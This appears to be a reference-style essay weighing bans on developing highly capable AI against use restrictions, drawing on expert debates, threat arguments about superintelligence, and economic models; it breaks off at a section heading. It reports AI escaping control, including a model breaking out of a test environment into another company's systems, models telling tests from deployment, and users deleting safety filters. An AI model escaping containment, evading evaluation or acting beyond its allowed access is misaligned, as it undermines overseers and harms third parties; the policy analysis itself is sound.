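# Banning the development of highly capable AI or regulating its use

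## What the two policies are and where they act

Governments that regard highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) as dangerous have two broad policy options. A development ban is a law that forbids building, training or possessing AI above some level of capability, regardless of its purpose. A use restriction is a law that allows a system to exist but forbids or sets conditions on particular uses or users. Release rules fall between the two. They let a company build a system but release it only after tests or official approval, or only with limits on access. The draft Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a development ban, while the EU AI Act combines use restrictions with release rules.

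These policies mostly concern general-purpose AI, software that can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer instead of doing one fixed job. This breadth makes the choice hard. A system that writes working code also helps to write malware, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and one that summarises scientific literature might help someone to plan an attack. A ban gives up the useful work along with the harmful, while a use restriction keeps most of the useful work but protects people only as far as authorities can find and stop those who mean harm.

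### Misuse, loss of control and obedient AI

The proposals respond to two different fears, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) excludes accidents and incompetence from the term. Loss of control is harm from AI that acts against the wishes of its developers and users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists crime, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the same distinction in a January 2026 essay and also divided misuse in two. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, his concerns included "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". The two kinds of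 misuse differ because a terrorist and a head of government get AI by different routes, and a rule about customers does little to restrain someone who owns the system.

Obedient AI is AI that reliably does what its controller wants. Assuming that AI is obedient rules out loss of control by definition. Some unintended harm is still possible, because a system can faithfully carry out a foolish order, and so are side effects such as lost jobs. But under this assumption a catastrophe nearly always requires a person who wants it, so the policy question narrows to what that person can get access to and do. Obedience also accounts for much of such a system's productivity, since an employer can give it a task without checking every step.

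The assumption doesn't specify who the controller is. A model that follows its developer's wishes can refuse a customer who asks for a nerve agent and still be obedient. If a thief copies the model, the thief becomes the controller.

Regulating use assumes that AI obeys the people using it, and many supporters of a ban reject that assumption. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that companies and nations are deluded in seeking the power to decide who gets superintelligence (AI that surpasses human experts at nearly all mental work) and how people use it, because no human institution could reliably control it. If that is right, a policy designed for obedient AI would not apply to the most capable systems. Less capable systems obey to varying degrees. Today's systems still fabricate information and give misleading advice, and developers cannot yet reduce such failures to the level that many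 high-stakes settings require.

Some writers call obedient AI "enslaved". The word usually comes from *Life 3.0* (2017), in which the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures, including "Enslaved God". Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, describes this as a superintelligence that humans confine and use to produce technology and wealth, with good or bad results "depending on the human controllers". In another of the twelve futures, "1984", a surveillance state imposes the harshest form of development ban, outlawing certain kinds of AI research and permanently halting progress toward superintelligence. In his April 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark said that some colleagues liked the enslaved god option. He also raised the worry that such power would corrupt whoever held it, moral qualms about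 enslaving superior minds, and the possibility that the system might outwit its keepers and break out. Assuming that the AI is obedient removes only the concern about a breakout.

The word would apply literally if such systems had moral status, meaning that they mattered morally for their own sake. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that makers might wrong even servants they had designed to be willing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the possibility that treating such systems as legal objects would bear on the absolute prohibition of slavery. Neither possibility has been established for present systems. *Artificial Persons* (2026) stops short of claiming that they are persons. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), Chesterman calls the analogy with emancipation "powerful but perilous" and thinks that states should not yet grant AI legal personality.

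### From training to final use

A developer first trains an AI system by running a model over very large collections of data. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model. Anyone with a copy of these strengths, called weights or parameters, and enough computer chips can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the data, specialised staff and computing resources needed to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars.

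A development ban acts here, so it needs a threshold above which training is illegal. The term "frontier model" doesn't set one because it is used in two ways. It usually means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, but Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, found that it is also used for any model above a fixed level of risk. A threshold tied to the best current models rises every year and stops covering older ones, while one tied to risk stays fixed and eventually covers models far behind the leaders.

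Legislators often use training compute instead, which is the amount of calculation spent on training. It correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and regulators can define and measure it fairly easily. A high threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford training runs that large. But Toner and Fist doubted that a compute threshold could work on its own for long. New methods may need less compute, and a strict rule gives developers a reason to count their compute in ways that keep them under the threshold, much as people split bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. Since Toner and Fist wrote, more of the gains in capability have come from refinements after the main training run and from extra computation while a system is answering, so a threshold that counts only the initial run misses part of what makes a model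 dangerous.

Supporters of a ban tend to want it narrow. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a ban on advanced AI research and development need not take away today's chatbots. Such a ban would give up the benefits of future systems but not those of existing ones, though a ban that also covered possession could reach existing models above its threshold. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the campaign group ControlAI likewise opposes a domestic ban on building data centres as a substitute. It argues that companies would still put their money and talent into superintelligence, so the law should prohibit developing superintelligence itself.

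The reason for acting so early is usually loss of control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that if a superintelligence is switched on before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, nobody could afterwards regain control of it or change its goals. A test before release would come too late, because the system would already be on. This argument does not apply to obedient AI, so a ban on it needs another justification, such as how easily a finished model leaks or the risk that its owner will be tempted to misuse it.

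Developers use trained models inside the company, sometimes well before any outsider can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes developers that already use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. Its priorities include secure ways for outside authorities to learn of internal deployments above regulatory thresholds. Rules that apply only from release do not cover this internal use. This is a serious gap for obedient AI, because an owner bent on seizing power could use it without releasing it.

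A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights, the model's trained parameters, on its own servers and let customers send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the company's. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Open-weight models have research and commercial benefits, especially for people with few resources. But the developer cannot recall them, they run where nobody is monitoring, and users can more easily remove their safeguards, which are the developer's measures to block, filter or monitor harmful requests. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

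A release rule therefore has its greatest effect just before the weights are published, because that is the last moment when a refusal can keep the model out of circulation. The quality of that decision depends on the tests behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. It also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment. That ability matters less if the AI is truly obedient to its testers, but the tests can still be poor predictors, since testers can fail to think of what a malicious customer will try.

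When customers use a model through a company's servers, that provider has ongoing control over access. It can filter requests and answers, check customers' identities, keep logs and close accounts. A use restriction can therefore apply to the provider as well as the user, for instance by requiring the provider to refuse certain customers or requests. An open-weight model may have no such provider, in which case authorities must find the user directly.

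Use restrictions apply most plainly at the point of final use, where a statute forbids an act, such as making sexual images of a real person without consent, but doesn't restrict the tool. Liability applies after harm has occurred. A court can make the wrongdoer pay damages or send them to prison, and the law can also place part of the loss on a company that made the harm possible. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American credit cards, where a federal act lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50 and so gives banks a reason to spend money on security. Liability is a weak protection against catastrophe, though, because no developer could compensate for a pandemic, and an attacker who expects to die or take power has little reason to fear a court.

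### The Misuse Chain and the price of breaking it

Anderljung and Hazell arrange such measures along a "Misuse Chain". Someone first has the capability, which includes the AI and whatever else the misuse requires. The misuse then causes harm, and society responds. A government can restrict the capability, reduce the harm, or improve the response. Development bans and most release rules restrict capability. So do many measures that don't involve AI models, such as checks on orders at companies that synthesise chemicals.

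Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI compared with other available tools. Where uplift is small, taking the AI away prevents little harm.

Nearly every measure against misuse also gets in the way of legitimate users. This is the misuse-use tradeoff: how much legitimate use a measure sacrifices for the misuse it prevents. Anderljung and Hazell express it as a product of two ratios. The Value Ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from use, each total being the number of cases times their average size. The Targetedness Ratio compares how hard the measure falls on misuse with how hard it falls on use. It depends on how often the measure catches real misuses for each legitimate use it catches by mistake, and on how much it reduces the value of each. (One sentence in the paper turns the ratio upside down; in the equation misuse is on top,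 so a higher figure is better.)

Capability restrictions tend to be poorly targeted because they act far from the harm and with little knowledge of context. For example, a question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from someone paid to defend it. Anderljung and Hazell would accept such restrictions more readily when measures that act closer to the harm do not work well enough, the potential harm is large, and the capability can be restricted with little damage to legitimate use.

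One of their cases is MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules. In 2021 two researchers changed it to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical warfare agents. The case meets all three conditions reasonably well: the harm could be severe, defence against such weapons is difficult, and access through an API would let the owner block highly toxic results while approving exceptions for researchers working on countermeasures. However, the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined attacker could build another.

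Spear phishing, which uses tailored messages to trick people into giving up secrets, is harder to restrict because the messages look much like ordinary marketing emails, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also hamper honest writers. Anderljung and Hazell see some use in logging suspicious requests but suspect that better screening of incoming mail would help more.

A development ban on general-purpose AI fits this standard poorly. It may well satisfy the conditions about severe harm and weak defences, but it fails the one about targeting because it removes every use of systems above the line. That is not a problem when a system does more harm than good, as in the paper's example of DeepNude, an application built to undress people in photographs. For a system that also does a great deal of valuable work, whether a ban is justified depends on how much harm it would prevent compared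 with the benefit lost.

### A break-even comparison

Suppose, using invented figures, that an obedient AI system would bring a benefit of 100 and an expected misuse loss of 300. The expected loss is the probability of a loss times its size, so 300 could represent a 1% chance of a loss of 30,000. The use restriction would remove 10% of the benefit in either version, and the ban would remove all of it.

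| Policy | Benefit kept | Misuse loss remaining | Net result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rule | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| Use restriction that stops 80% of misuse | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| Use restriction that stops 60% of misuse | 90 | 120 | −30 |
| Perfect development ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Development ban that leaves 20% of the misuse loss | 0 | 60 | −60 |

The use restriction has to stop more than 70% of misuse to do better than a perfect ban, but only more than 50% to do better than the leaky ban. The leaky ban does so badly because law-abiding people give up the whole benefit while some of those who ignore the law still do harm. Even the weaker use restriction, at −30, does better than any ban that leaves more than 10% of the misuse loss in place.

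Let *B* be the benefit, *L* the loss from misuse, *c* the share of the benefit that the use restriction removes, *s* the share of misuse it prevents, and *r* the share of the loss that remains under the ban. The use restriction is better when (1 − *c*)*B* is greater than (1 − *s* − *r*)*L*. A larger possible catastrophe therefore favours the ban only if the ban would allow less misuse than the use restriction.

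Anderljung and Hazell's product shows whether a measure is worth having at all, but it cannot by itself settle the choice between two measures. The product is 18 for the use restriction that stops 60% of misuse, which prevents 180 of harm and gives up 10 of benefit, and 3 for the perfect ban. Yet the perfect ban has the better net result. Choosing between them requires comparing the extra harm prevented with the extra benefit lost. Moving from the weaker use restriction to the perfect ban prevents a further 120 of harm and gives up a further 90 of benefit, so it is worth doing. Moving from the stronger restriction to the ban gives up the same 90 of benefit but prevents only 60 of harm, so it is not worth doing.

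All of this assumes that the system obeys its users. If the system also carried an expected loss of more than 30 from escaping control, and rules about users did nothing to reduce that loss, the perfect ban would beat the stronger use restriction too.

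## The arguments for forbidding development and for regulating use

Supporters of the two policies disagree in large part about timing. Those who would regulate use think that harm begins when someone uses a model and that legal restrictions can wait until then, while those who would forbid development think that by then it may be too late. Supporters of a ban mostly fear loss of control and supporters of use rules mostly fear misuse, so a good reply to one group can leave the other's main concern unanswered.

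### Whether a model can do harm before anyone uses it

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, made the basic case for regulating use in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He writes that a trained model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and that it has no effect on the world until someone connects it to a system that can act. He concludes that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity, and that the law should target people who use a model harmfully, not those who developed it, as it does with computers, pens and paper. He would also require anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, with safety checks and audits before some connections are made.

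His premise holds for weights stored on a disk, but it holds less well during development, because developers have to run an advanced system to train and test it, sometimes with access to tools and a network. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), head of ControlAI, argues that the leading companies are trying to build systems that would pursue their own objectives and could overpower any country's security forces. He says their engineers do not know how to prevent this, and cites Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Even if one laboratory found a solution, he adds, nothing would stop a rival from going ahead without it. He concludes that states should sign a treaty prohibiting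 the development of superintelligence and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tries to develop it. He wants this soon, because better algorithms and chips could make it possible for small groups to build superintelligence.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, answered him a month later in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. Kaplan denies that computers have goals beyond their instructions, and he expects that a superintelligent system would sit and wait for input. He also denies that self-improvement can accelerate indefinitely, since nearly every process reaches a limit. A programmer might cut a browser's response time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but no browser will fetch a page before the user asks for it. As for the break-in, OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced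 exploitation, and the model finished its task and reported the results. Kaplan would therefore restrict what people may do with AI but not how capable it may become.

Parts of this reply are weak. The browser in his example becomes a hundred times faster before it reaches its limit, and a limit on AI that far above human ability would not reassure anyone who shares Miotti's fear. A system can also escape control without having goals of its own. When OpenAI asked for an attack inside a test, the system attacked another company.

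Miotti says that superintelligent systems would not be tools that people can wield, so his argument, like others that rest on loss of control, does not apply to AI that obeys people.

If AI is obedient, Howard's premise is nearly true by definition, because somebody has to give the harmful order. But his conclusion doesn't follow. A bomb hurts no one until someone sets it off, yet the law still controls who may make one. Max Tegmark used this comparison against Dean Ball in a podcast debate, Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (November 2025). Tegmark may not start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, even if he sincerely promises to be careful, because one mistake would be too many and he could never pay for the damage.

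### Whether anyone can certify a general-purpose model

A statement published the month before by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute prompted the debate. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Ball had been the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was at a think tank at the time of the debate. He has since joined OpenAI, which he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a commercial interest in the question.

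Ball's central argument, in the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, is that a general model has no fixed purpose for a regulator to judge it by. Nobody can prove that an aeroplane will never crash, so aviation authorities require positive statements about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade. They can do so because everyone knows what a turbine blade is for. A regulator of general models would need either very narrow powers or authority over almost everything, and Ball expects democratic politics to produce the second. Industries and professions that AI threatens would then use the approval process to block it. If the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would not be very worried about the result. But a panel of interest groups asked whether the same model might put people out of work could easily reject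 a useful product.

He concludes that the law should regulate the activity AI is used for, just as a health inspector checks a restaurant's sandwiches rather than the computers it uses to order ham.

Tegmark's answer is that a regulator need not know what a product is for if the law states which outcomes are unacceptable. His examples are helping terrorists to make biological weapons and overthrowing the government. The company would then have to show independent experts, with numbers, that the risk is small enough. Builders of nuclear reactors already do this, he said, by calculating that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. His other example was thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. No lawmaker could have predicted that harm, but a duty to run trials could have exposed it. (Tegmark said that the drug had maimed over 100,000 American babies.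 In fact it harmed something over 10,000 children, few of them American, because the US regulator had withheld approval. The true history helps his argument.)

By the end of the exchange, Tegmark was defending a duty to prove safety before launch rather than the statement itself. That duty is a rule about release, and it becomes a ban only for systems that nobody can prove safe. Tegmark thinks superintelligence is one of them for now. Ball remarked in closing that Tegmark had spent little time on the ban itself. Ball also conceded that if someone could turn the worry into an empirical test with an acceptable threshold, he would be willing to require it, though he thought the companies would probably run it without a law.

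The standard of proof for misuse is harder to set than either man acknowledged. As Howard points out, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device will never be used to cause harm. A regulator could ask for a low probability of a particular disaster, but that probability depends on who gets the model and what else they have, and the developer may not know either.

It is also hard to define what a ban would forbid. Ball feared that any statutory definition of superintelligence would also cover a harmless system that solves mathematical problems and advances science. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban in September 2026, and critics soon made the same complaint about his bill. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the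 bill's sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits that the bill would ban.

### Whether existing law can wait for the harm

Ball's wider case for regulating use is that even clever people usually guess wrong about which harms a new technology will bring, as he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. His example was the EU AI Act, which omits much of what now worries voters. Courts already let injured people sue, he said, which gives companies a reason to build in protections before anything goes wrong. He therefore thinks legislators should rely on existing law, watch for harms it fails to deal with, and pass narrow statutes against those. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer similarly prefers generally applicable regulation to state ownership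 or central control.

A society can learn from harm only if it survives the first instance largely intact. Tegmark accepts that trial and error worked for fire and for cars, where seat belts and speed limits came after people had died. But he argues that technology eventually becomes too powerful for this method, and that hydrogen bombs have already passed that point. Ball conceded most of this in the Cognitive Revolution debate. He agreed that no lawsuit could compensate for the losses from a pandemic, and that such tail risks (very unlikely but enormous losses) are a classic case for preventive public policy.

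He would act at physical choke points. An attacker still needs a laboratory and someone to synthesise the genetic material, whatever model they use, and a synthesis company can screen its orders. Howard suggests the same approach for benchtop DNA printers. Securing all of them would be a big job, he argues, but smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. This is a good answer to biological threats, but it does much less against a cyberattack, which may need no laboratory or supplier.

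Ball has also changed his mind in response to evidence, which few people in this dispute can show they have done. In early 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from large models, because he doubted that more training of the usual kind would produce dangerous biological or hacking skills. He said that a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his view. OpenAI released one, called o1, around the time the governor vetoed the bill, and it scored much higher than earlier models on biology and hacking tests. A year later, Ball supported the narrower SB 53.

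Ball and Tegmark still disagree mostly about a probability. Asked how likely an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was over ten years without further regulation, Ball said about 0.01%, a figure he later described as made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies may legally launch superintelligence. With the invented loss of 30,000 from the break-even comparison, Ball's figure gives an expected loss of 3 and Tegmark's gives over 27,000. The perfect ban overtook the stronger use restriction at an expected loss of 30, or a probability of 0.1%. If the loss were ten times larger, as someone thinking of extinction might assume, even Ball's figure would reach the break-even point. A low probability is therefore not enough to justify choosing use rules over a ban unless the possible loss is also limited.

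### Hidden abilities, failing safeguards and copies

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the standard case for intervening before release. It gives three reasons, all of which would hold even if AI were perfectly obedient.

Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because training a language model to predict the next fragment of text produces a system that can do many things nobody specified. A law that applies only after someone has demonstrated a danger will therefore come late. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues in 2023 defined frontier models by abilities that they *could* have, such as letting a non-expert make a chemical weapon. This definition will sometimes cover a model that turns out to be harmless. They did not think that any model deployed at the time had such abilities. By April 2026 Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model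 because of the model's skill at hacking.

Their second reason is that safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and other companies build the model into products that the developer never sees. The choke points that Ball favours would catch some of what those safeguards miss.

Finally, models spread beyond the developer's control, whether by theft or by publication. Howard agrees that copying is easy, but he would let everyone have the models because nobody can contain them, and he would trust the honest majority to find threats and build defences. Kaplan gives the example of an AI that could design a deadly virus but might also help develop the vaccine. Whether Howard's approach would work depends on whether defence keeps up with attack. Many well-equipped defenders could help a great deal against fraud or ordinary hacking. With a pandemic, it matters less that most people mean well,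 because a single attacker can start one and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

None of this leads Anderljung and colleagues to a ban. They propose safety standards, reporting to regulators, and possibly licences for deploying frontier models or even for developing them. After a risk assessment a company might release a model freely, release it with safeguards, or not release it at all. Howard observes that many of the authors have links to OpenAI or Google, which could afford to comply. (The paper thanks Howard himself for feedback.)

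The argument from copying may support a ban better than it supports licensing. A licensed developer holds the weights that thieves want, and a rule about customers doesn't apply to a thief. If nobody trains the model, there is nothing to steal, but a ban loses this advantage if it exempts anyone.

### Who keeps the technology

Howard's strongest objection to controls on development is that they would concentrate power. He reasons that the only way to make a general model safe for the public is to withhold it and offer a narrow, filtered service instead. The company's employees would still have the full model, which is far more capable than the service. They could use it to build better models, so their lead would grow. Everyone who wants money or power would then try to join them, rob them or take over the licensing board. Howard fears that the resulting gap in power could destroy society,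 and he expects the board to become perhaps the most powerful body in the world.

Ball extends the objection to outright bans. He says researchers cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe by thought alone, and at some point have to build large parts of it under controlled conditions. A ban would have to let an approved group do this, he argues, and that group, perhaps a cartel of governments, would hold a monopoly. He fears a society in which a few people control the technology, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges and everyone else has little say. He thinks licensing makes that outcome more likely.

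Supporters of a ban reply that they want no exempt group. Miotti writes that no country has an interest in anyone building such a system, "including itself". If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* likewise aims to prevent anybody from building superintelligence. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI smarter than humans would concentrate power in the companies or governments that controlled it, or in the AI itself if nobody did, so stopping it is the first step towards spreading power. The ban's supporters have the better argument here, provided that the ban has no exceptions. A permanent ban like the one Sanders wants could meet that condition. The Future of Life Institute's version is harder to reconcile with that condition, because it ends when scientists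 agree that superintelligence is safe, and somebody may have to do Ball's experiments to get them to agree.

Without a ban, the law still has to deal with misuse by the people who run AI developers, and rules about customers barely apply to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that laws for frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law could at least cover what a company does internally, if an inspector can see it.

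States are harder to restrain, because they write the rules. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in early 2026 shows how weak a contract can be. As Ball described it to Mounk, Anthropic agreed in June 2024 to supply its model Claude for classified work, on condition that the department did not use it for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept both conditions. A few months later, a new official judged the restrictions too onerous and tried to renegotiate. When Anthropic refused to give up those two conditions, the department dropped the company and designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label Mounk says it usually reserves for firms such as Huawei. That designation discourages other suppliers from insisting on similar terms.

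A statute would be stronger, since a department cannot renegotiate it. But statutes have gaps, and AI can widen them without anyone breaking the law. American agencies generally need a warrant to collect private information about citizens, yet they may buy commercial data and analyse it. Ball points out that the cost of analysis used to protect ordinary people, because no agency would pay an analyst to follow the movements of someone unimportant. Millions of AI agents could do it for almost nothing. Obedient AI also removes the protection that comes from people's ability to refuse. Aguirre notes that a person who wants a chemical weapon today must find chemists and persuade them to do something plainly wrong, and that a government that wants to abuse its citizens likewise depends on officials and soldiers who might refuse.

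Rules on use can bind a government only if someone outside its command can see what it does and stop it. Courts and legislatures sometimes can, but secrecy makes this harder in the settings that matter most. Discretion over releases is also a problem. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that the US government was in effect licensing frontier models while nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Agreements between states face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times columnist fears surveillance and autonomous weapons in the hands of states and companies. The columnist wants a pact between the United States and China but expects that attempts at regulation will probably fail.

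A ban that exempts the state could be worse than either a full ban or a use restriction. Suppose that private people cause 200 of the earlier misuse loss of 300 and the state causes 100, and ignore any benefit from the state's own use. A perfect ban without exemptions nets 0. A use restriction that gives up 10% of the benefit, stops 80% of private misuse and does nothing about the state keeps 90 of benefit and leaves 140 of loss, for a net result of −50. A ban that works on everybody except the state gives up the whole benefit and leaves the state's 100 of loss, so it nets −100. It would do better than the use restriction only if the restriction stopped less than 55% of private misuse. These figures are also too favorable to the exempting ban, because they leave out any increase in state misuse when courts, journalists and political opponents have no comparable AI. Someone who mainly fears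 terrorists might still choose the exempting ban, but someone who mainly fears a coup should not.

### Whether limited tools would be enough

Aguirre disputes the assumption behind all these comparisons that a ban destroys the benefit. In *Keep the Future Human* he describes AI along three dimensions: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). He argues that the danger is greatest when a system matches or exceeds the best humans on all three at once, and that systems high on only one or two can supply most of what people want. He concludes that governments should forbid the combination and let companies build everything else, which he calls Tool AI.

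Aguirre would still allow many kinds of AI. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly capable at only one thing. He would also allow general systems at human level, and combinations of several components that people can monitor. He argues that physics does not need an artificial physicist because it already has physicists, who would welcome better tools. Tegmark made the same case to Ball, citing self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Kaplan overlooks this position when, in his reply to Miotti, he cites self-driving cars as the sort of benefit his opponents would throw away. Aguirre and Tegmark would both allow such cars, since they are autonomous but narrow.

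Aguirre admits that cures for disease would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still the better choice, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later, while a fatal mistake would be permanent. The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime of diseases that a more powerful system would have cured. His estimate that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" is a judgement that he does not support with measurements.

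He acknowledges that tools are not safe. His answer to whether societies can manage them is "a clear...maybe", provided the tools stay roughly as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. A tool that does a chemist's work for anyone who asks can be misused even if it never acts on its own, so he wants strong restrictions on what developers may release publicly. For systems that do act on their own, he would require a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

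The most serious objection is that useful tools tend to become agents, and much of the evidence for this comes from Aguirre's own account of the industry. He writes that the largest prize is a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion of yearly output, and that companies hope to win it by replacing workers instead of assisting them. Several companies had informally named 2025 "the year of the agent". A tool that stops for approval at each step uses up its owner's time, so a competitor who skips approval will be faster. Turning a tool into an agent can also take little technical work. Someone can write a program that feeds a model's answers back to it as new instructions and connects it to a browser or a bank account, so that a model its developer trained and sold as a passive adviser works by itself.

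If a model is general and intelligent enough, someone can make it dangerous by adding autonomy after it is trained. A ban on training can prevent this only if it also stops models from becoming that general and intelligent. This is one reason Aguirre wants caps on the computation used to run models as well as to train them. Without such caps, limiting autonomy requires a rule about how people deploy models they already have. Such a rule is a use restriction, and it depends on finding those who break it.

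Limiting an obedient AI's autonomy would also remove much of what makes it productive. Aguirre would accept that loss because he believes many dangers remain even when AI does what people want: a few companies could absorb most of the economy, more people could obtain new weapons, and rival powers could go to war to stop each other from getting ahead.

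## Economic models of adopting a technology that can be misused

Aguirre's view that humanity would lose little by waiting depends partly on what it could learn in the meantime. If a few more years would show whether AI has disastrous uses, a temporary loss of output may be worth accepting. Since 2023 several economists have modeled this choice. Their models mostly deal with technology that does what its users want but harms other people, so they apply to obedient AI better than the arguments about superintelligence do.

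### A disaster that may never come

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one. The old technology's quality, QO, grows at a rate gO, and the new technology's quality, QN, grows at a faster rate, gN. A sector that uses the new technology produces α × QN a year, where α measures how well the technology suits the sector. In the main version of the model, α is the same in every sector.

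Acemoglu and Lensman call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Society currently believes that this will happen with probability μ. If a disaster is going to happen, it arrives at a rate λ, so λ = 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. From then on, every sector still using the technology causes damage of δ × QN a year, where δ differs between sectors. Damage is proportional to quality because misuse relies on the same abilities as productive use. For example, a model that writes better also writes better disinformation. Most sectors would then want to return to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being unable to. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

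Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. By Bayes' rule, the odds that one is coming, μ/(1 − μ), shrink at the rate λ. If λ is 0.1 per year, a 40% probability of disaster falls to 20% after about ten years and to 10% after another eight.

Suppose the new technology would produce 100 a year in a sector and the old one produces 66.7, so switching gains 33.3 a year. The drawback is the chance of getting stuck, which in any year is μ × λ × η, or 1% if μ = 0.2, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5.

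A stuck sector loses the output it would have had from the old technology. If society discounts the future at ρ = 5% a year and the old technology grows at 1%, that output is worth 66.7/(0.05 − 0.01), or 1,667. The sector also suffers any damage that exceeds its output. If δ = 1.2, the damage is 120 a year against output of 100. The net loss of 20 grows at 3% a year, in line with the new technology's quality, so it is worth 20/(0.05 − 0.03), or 1,000. The two losses total 2,667. A 1% chance each year of losing that much is an expected loss of 26.7 a year, which is less than the gain of 33.3, so this sector should switch.

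The same comparison for any sector gives a threshold L. A sector should adopt the new technology if its δ is below

L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gO)].

Here q is the logarithm of QN/QO, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's, or 2/3 in the example. The first fraction in the square brackets is the yearly gain from switching divided by the yearly chance of getting stuck. The second is the value of the old output that a stuck sector gives up. The difference between them is the largest net damage worth risking, and multiplying by ρ − gN converts this present value into a yearly amount.

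With α = 1 and damages spread evenly between 1 and 3 times output, the threshold gives these results:

| Belief in a disaster (μ) | Growth of new technology (gN) | Threshold (L) | Sectors that should adopt |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 40% | 3% | 1.00 | None |
| 20% | 3% | 1.33 | One in six |
| 20% | 4% | 1.17 | One in twelve |
| 10% | 3% | 2.00 | Half |

At a belief of 40%, the best policy amounts to a temporary ban on all use. The table holds the quality gap between the old and new technologies fixed, but in the model the gap widens while people wait. The belief takes eight years to fall from 20% to 10%. Over that time, the old technology falls from 67% to 57% of the new one's quality, and the share that should adopt rises to about 72%, instead of the half it would reach with a fixed gap.

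### Why faster growth calls for more delay

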